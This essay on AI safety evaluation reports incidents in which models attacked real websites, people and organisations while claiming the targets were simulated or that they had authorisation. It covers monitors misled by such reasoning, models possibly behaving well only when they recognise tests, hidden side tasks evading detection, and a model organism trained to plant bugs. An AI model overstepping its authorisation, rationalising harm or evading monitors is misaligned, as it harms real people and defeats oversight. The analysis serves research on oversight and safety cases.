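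Claude Opus 4.7 called its target a real website in its reasoning and never claimed that it was simulated. When researchers asked, it agreed in 89% of cases that the company was real, but it also said in 75% of cases that it had authorisation. Adding a record of the company's history to make it look more real did not change how often the model acted against the target, which stayed at about two thirds of cases. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. These results suggest that the model assumed without grounds that it had permission. Anthropic did not need activations to find this, because a closer reading of the transcript would have been enough to correct the July account of Opus 4.7.

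The assessment shows that a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tested new monitors that check models' chains of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. An internal detector might have helped where the reasoning was misleading, but the current one gave a signal in only 19% of the relevant actions and its false-alarm rate is unknown, so it could hardly have justified stopping a run.

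Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check what the model wrote and did, but they can't recompute the activation readings without the model's weights. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation of the incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In late October, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) still described METR's review as upcoming. The September conclusions therefore rest on Anthropic's analysis of its own models. To check the part of that analysis that concerns the model's internals, METR would need to run the instruments itself, preferably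 on runs where it had reason to expect no hidden doubts.

### Better training or better recognition of tests?

Mythos 5 also overstepped its limits in cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic and the institute both investigated the incident and published their findings on 23 October.

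For the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often gave invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from several companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Mythos 5 never gave an invalid argument that its targets were real. Careless errors should sometimes favor that conclusion, so the one-sided pattern is a sign of motivated reasoning.

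The institute repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the attack rate did not fall. In September, Anthropic had found that an unambiguous statement did stop the attack. The results may differ because the incidents were different, but the position of the warning may also matter. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just received, while the institute put its correction in a summary of earlier events, and Anthropic's reminders about scope became much less effective within a few turns.

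Even without evidence from activations, both investigations give reason to doubt a model that says it believes it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This rule is sensible for Mythos 5, but evaluators who applied it to every model would count some harmless play in obviously fictional exercises as misconduct. They still have to judge whether a model had good reason to think nobody could get hurt.

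Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the institute both found that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, but the institute says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious only because they recognised they were being evaluated.

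Neither body claims to have established its explanation, so their positions are closer than the word "disagree" suggests. Anthropic does have some evidence from September, when it reported that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation held back from training. But a model may recognise that evaluation too. Low attack rates in replays are about equally likely under both explanations, so they hardly help to choose between them. The explanations have different implications for real use, where a model that had only learned to recognise tests might behave as badly as Mythos 5.

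A probe for evaluation awareness might help show whether training has made a newer model more careful in general or only when it suspects a test. Suppose the model attacks in 30% of simulated runs. If it is more careful in general, it might attack in about 30% of runs whether or not the probe indicates suspicion. If its caution depends on recognizing a test, it might attack in 5% of runs with a high probe reading and 80% of the rest, which also averages 30% if two thirds of the readings are high. Only the probe readings would distinguish the two cases, because the overall attack rate is the same.

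"The model recognises a test" can mean two things here. The model may represent everyone in the scenario as unreal, which gives it an excuse to attack, as Mythos 5 did, or it may represent somebody as assessing its conduct, which gives it a reason to hold back. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. A probe that does not distinguish the two representations could show high readings whether or not the model attacked. Researchers would need to measure them separately, and should then suppress each in turn, as with Sonnet 4.5. If the newer models attacked more once they no longer represented somebody as assessing them, that would support the institute's suspicion. If their conduct stayed the same, that would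 support Anthropic's explanation, provided the suppression had worked.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses internal measurements that Anthropic has since published in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Taken at face value, these figures mean that test awareness shaped a choice in about a third of transcripts from two of the newer models, which makes the institute's caution more reasonable. But Mythos 5 isn't among the four, so we can't tell from these figures whether its successors recognise tests more often than it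 did.

The method also can't fully support the causal claim in a score of 6 or more, which is supposed to mean that the readings connect awareness to a concrete choice. A judge who sees a sign of awareness just before a choice doesn't know what the model would have chosen without it. As cheema objects, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For a safety argument, this matters more than how often the model is aware, because the test results are just as informative if awareness doesn't change the behaviour.

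## What place do internal claims have in safety cases and regulation?

A developer that has measured how often its model suspects it is being tested still has to show how that measurement should affect a decision about the model. In aerospace, nuclear power and car-making, engineers set out such reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before any evidence can show that a system is safe enough.

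### A small safety case

A safety case has a top claim, sub-claims that support it, and evidence for each sub-claim. Its writers also look for defeaters, which are reasons why a step in the argument may fail. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. The first is a reason to think the conclusion is false, as when a wall looks red but a reliable friend tells you it is white. The second weakens the evidence for the conclusion without showing that it is false, as when you learn that a red lamp is shining on the wall. Evaluation awareness is a defeater of the second kind, because it makes a model's good behaviour weaker evidence that the model is safe.

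Here is a small case about sabotage, with invented figures:

- Top claim: as a coding agent inside the company, the model poses no unacceptable risk of sabotage.
  - Claim A: the model is unlikely to attempt sabotage.
    - A1: it worked honestly in 400 simulated jobs that gave it chances to do otherwise.
    - A2: in most of those jobs, it did not take the situation for a test. The evidence is a probe that stayed below its threshold in 380 of them.
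  - Claim B: monitors would catch an attempt in time. The evidence is an exercise in which staff posed as saboteurs.

Only A2 is about internals. It is meant to remove the defeater that threatens the step from A1 to A, and it doesn't show that the model has good aims. How well it removes the defeater depends on the probe's error rates. If the probe flags 2% of the jobs in which the model didn't suspect a test and half of those in which it did, the model suspected a test in about 25 of the 400 jobs. If the probe catches only a tenth of the real cases, the model suspected a test in about 150. A2 is true either way, but those 150 jobs might include most of the ones that offered a good opportunity for sabotage.

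A2 therefore needs further claims about the instrument, and each has its own defeater.

| Claim about the probe | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| It works on the final version of the model | Researchers built it on an earlier version, and later training moved the representation | New error rates from the final version |
| It works in long coding jobs | Its training examples were short chats | Coding jobs in which other methods show what the model suspected |
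| It catches suspicion that the model doesn't write down | Researchers checked it only on runs with written remarks | Questions after the run, or changes to how realistic the job looks |
| Nobody trained the model against it | The model learned to avoid the reading and still suspects tests | Training records, and a second instrument that played no part in training |
| The team fixed the threshold in advance | The team tried several thresholds and reported the one with the fewest alarms | A dated plan for the analysis |

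Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of each of these five claims. If the claims are independent, she should be only 59% sure that all five are true. If they are not, that figure could be as low as 50%. If any one is false, A2 may still be true, but the probe no longer supports it. A report that states only "the model did not recognise the tests" leaves out all five claims.

### What published proposals ask for

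Two early proposals show where internal evidence might fit. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds: it cannot cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it is trustworthy though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, by Mikita Balesni and colleagues, also from 2024, uses similar categories. A developer can argue that a model is unable to scheme, that its scheming could do no harm, or that control measures would hold, and can add evidence that the model is aligned. The search it proposes for a "scheming" direction in the model's activations is part of the evidence about alignment.

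Arguments from inability and control mostly don't need evidence from activations, since developers can test what a model is able to do. But they assume that those tests show the model's full capabilities. A model that deliberately underperforms would look less capable than it is, so even these arguments may need a way to detect this.

Feakins and colleagues criticise this literature from the perspective of safety assurance, the engineering discipline that developed safety cases. They argue that alignment researchers' borrowing from the discipline has significant limitations, and they rework existing sketches into a case study on deceptive alignment and dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Internal evidence compares especially poorly with the evidence available in older industries. An engineer who cites a pressure gauge can produce its calibration certificate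 and the failure record of thousands of similar gauges, whereas a researcher who cites a deception probe usually has a few test sets, none of which contains a known case of the danger she is worried about.

OpenAI accepts that AI safety cases fall short of those in aviation or nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI argues that developers should meanwhile have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to this stage of training, not to a model's later use.

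In one of the guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that block further work. Those thresholds depend on measuring test awareness accurately. Judging by written remarks alone, Claude Opus 4.6 would have seemed less aware of tests than Opus 4.5, but its answers to later questions suggested it was more aware. An internal measure, such as a probe, could correct this. But a blocking threshold also gives developers a reason to lower the measured awareness, and they might do so by changing what the probe detects while the model still suspects it is being tested.

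By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it now requires stronger evidence of "aligned behavior" throughout training. It also evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Both measures concern behaviour, broadly defined to include written reasoning. OpenAI adds that during training it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and network controls. A developer who argues mainly from containment needs to know less about the model's goals, and so has less use for a probe.

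### How much Anthropic's argument rests on internals

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, shows how one developer used internal evidence in an actual decision. It rates the risk of harmful autonomous action as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt such an action and how likely an attempt was to succeed.

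Anthropic reasoned by elimination about whether the model would attempt sabotage. Its assessment had found reckless behaviour in pursuit of assigned tasks, and occasional dishonesty about that behaviour, but no sign of hidden goals. Either the model had no further dangerous tendencies, or it had concealed them, or the assessment had failed to bring them out. Anthropic thought concealment unlikely because the model was poor at keeping secrets. In one set of tests, the model had to complete a hidden side task while reasoning at length in writing. It escaped detection only about 3.8% of the time, though earlier models had hardly ever done so. Anthropic's main argument that the assessment had not missed anything was that its staff had used the model heavily for real work, in conditions that probably included opportunities for every kind of sabotage it was considering. It concluded with "moderate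 confidence" that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk.

None of those steps requires reading activations. Internal evidence appears in two other places. The first is a remark, carried over from the February report on Opus 4.6, that a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models is reassuring. The second is an experiment Anthropic calls realism steering, in which researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested, as they had with Sonnet 4.5. This made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

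This experiment plays the same role as A2 in the small case. Anthropic uses it, together with the record of real work, to argue that evaluation awareness does not undermine its conclusion. It relies first on the record of real work, because staff were giving the model actual tasks and there was no test to recognise. It uses steering to cover extreme or adversarial situations that don't arise in ordinary office use. Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real, though it cites Hua and colleagues (2025) as support for the method in general. It also did not use steering in its most realistic tests, where the model had real tools.

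How much that concession costs can be estimated with invented numbers. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 4% chance that the model would misbehave in extreme situations, but only if it took them for real. If steering would expose half of such models, and never makes a harmless one look dangerous, the clean result lowers her estimate to

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.5}{0.96 + 0.04 \times 0.5} \approx 2.0\%$$

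If steering would expose only a tenth of them, her estimate falls to 3.6%. Anthropic could narrow this range by training a model organism that commits sabotage only when it classifies a situation as real, then checking whether steering exposes the sabotage.

In its latest exercise with a model organism, Anthropic trained a model to introduce bugs into code, but only after people had used it several times with the same external memory file. The alignment audit missed this behaviour, although audits had succeeded in three earlier exercises. That failure is a reason for caution about audits in general. Anthropic's monitors did detect the harmful behaviour, so the part of the safety case that relied on monitoring still held.

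Removing the steering result from Anthropic's safety case would hardly change the conclusion about ordinary work at the company, but the argument about extreme situations would lose its main answer to the problem that the model may recognize when it is being tested. Anthropic considers six ways that sabotage could happen. For five of them, it rates the model's likely lack of any inclination to cause harm as a "moderate" safeguard. For the sixth, in which copies of the model keep running inside the company without permission, it rates this safeguard as weak but the lack of any inclination to misuse such copies as moderate. Internal evidence therefore supports part of a safeguard that the company doesn't consider strong.

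In one respect, the internal evidence about Mythos Preview was sounder than the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries not to train its models against the tools it later uses to evaluate them. It reports two exceptions for Mythos Preview, both involving written reasoning. The larger was a technical error that gave the programs that assign rewards access to this reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Anthropic reports none for monitors that read activations.

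Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised more like a safety case. It argues for eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. None of the eight is stated in terms of features or activations. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, so better internal evidence would still help most in assessing evaluation awareness.

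### A sound conclusion with a weak argument

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and more than once it has accepted a conclusion without fully accepting the case for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research. It wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. It also wanted Anthropic to improve its surveys of how staff used the model, with different framing, larger samples and more finely graded answers. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *Anthropic Versus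 Anthropic*, thezvi also says that METR questions the risk report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

A model can turn out to be harmless even if the probe in its safety case didn't work, so a reviewer has to judge each branch of the argument separately. What she can judge depends on the material she can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer in that position can notice that an argument lacks a claim about the probe's miss rate, but not that somebody ran the probe on the wrong layer.

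### What a legal rule could ask

Developers now also write for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to explain how its practices fit the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which belongs to the EU AI Act, and a Californian law on transparency in frontier AI.

A rule of this kind can refer to internals in its list of methods that developers use and in its list of things that outside evaluators may examine. The second list matters more for confirmation, because a rule that encourages developers to use internal methods but gives evaluators no access to activations will produce claims that nobody else can check. If the rule gives evaluators access without prescribing a method, they can decide whether any current one is worth using. Requiring a particular probe score by law would be premature, because researchers don't yet agree on what the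 scores measure, and developers would start training models to meet the requirement.

### When only the developer can look

Some invented numbers show how much weaker an internal result becomes for people who can't check it. Suppose a developer has an excellent detector that would stay silent on a dangerous model only 1% of the time and always stays silent on a safe one. For the developer, silence lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 0.1%. An outsider has only the published result. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it would have looked clean whatever the model was like, because of a coding error or because the company chose which results to publish. For her, the likelihood ratio is

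$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.01 \approx 0.31$$

and the probability of danger falls only to 3.3%. Even a perfect detector would leave it at 3.2%. Once an instrument is fairly good, better checking therefore does more for the public than a better instrument.

Outsiders can also have trouble checking behavioural claims, but less than they have with internal ones. The AI Security Institute, for instance, could investigate Mythos 5's behaviour for itself, but an outsider who wants to check an activation needs the weights or the developer's help.

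METR's recent work at Anthropic shows the extent and limits of outside access. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from the published report. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said this evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. The public therefore has METR's judgement, which is worth more than the company's word alone, but can't retrace the reasoning behind it.

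### Wider access and the objections to it

Some proposals would place outsiders inside AI companies. Anthropic has said that it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and share evidence about internal incidents, whether AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how fast automation is accelerating research. In examining internal incidents, METR wants to look at whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. The same question applies to activation-based detectors, and to answer it, an evaluator would need to run the detector on versions of the model from before and after that training.

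Seth and Sankarapu propose a secure computing environment in which an outside body reruns the developer's tests. This would give evaluators less freedom but would keep the weights where they are. A more limited option is a blind trial, in which the outside body would supply models, some with planted flaws, and the developer would run its instrument on them with settings fixed in advance. The trial would give the public an independent error rate for the instrument, but it wouldn't show that the developer honestly reported the reading from its own new model.

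Preparing for outside review can itself reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling material to share with METR, the company found a set of transcripts its own search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. METR's *Updates* describes an outside test in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar test of a deception probe would ask outsiders to produce deceptive runs that the probe fails to flag.

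The most obvious objection to giving evaluators access to a model's internals is security. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a good reason not to hand out weights, but a much weaker reason not to let evaluators run an instrument on the developer's own machines.

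McCandlish's concern about competitors is also partly justified, because research data can reveal how a company builds its models. But a probe's miss rate and false-alarm rate reveal very little about this, so a developer could publish them while keeping the details of the model secret.

A harder objection is that models may learn from what developers disclose. Anthropic withheld descriptions of some weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search results and future training data, and it admits that its safeguards rely significantly on secrecy. A published description of how a deception probe works might help a later model evade it. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing such details only with evaluators, but then the public has to trust the evaluators.

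That trust is difficult to establish while companies control the access. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers give it free use of their models. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any passage. It redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Such terms let readers see where evidence is missing, but Mother Jones describes the arrangement as far from the independence expected of bank examiners. With a legal right of access, evaluators would no longer have to stay on good terms with the companies they judge. They would still need time on the company's machines and enough knowledge of the model's training to tell whether a given probe had been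 used in it.
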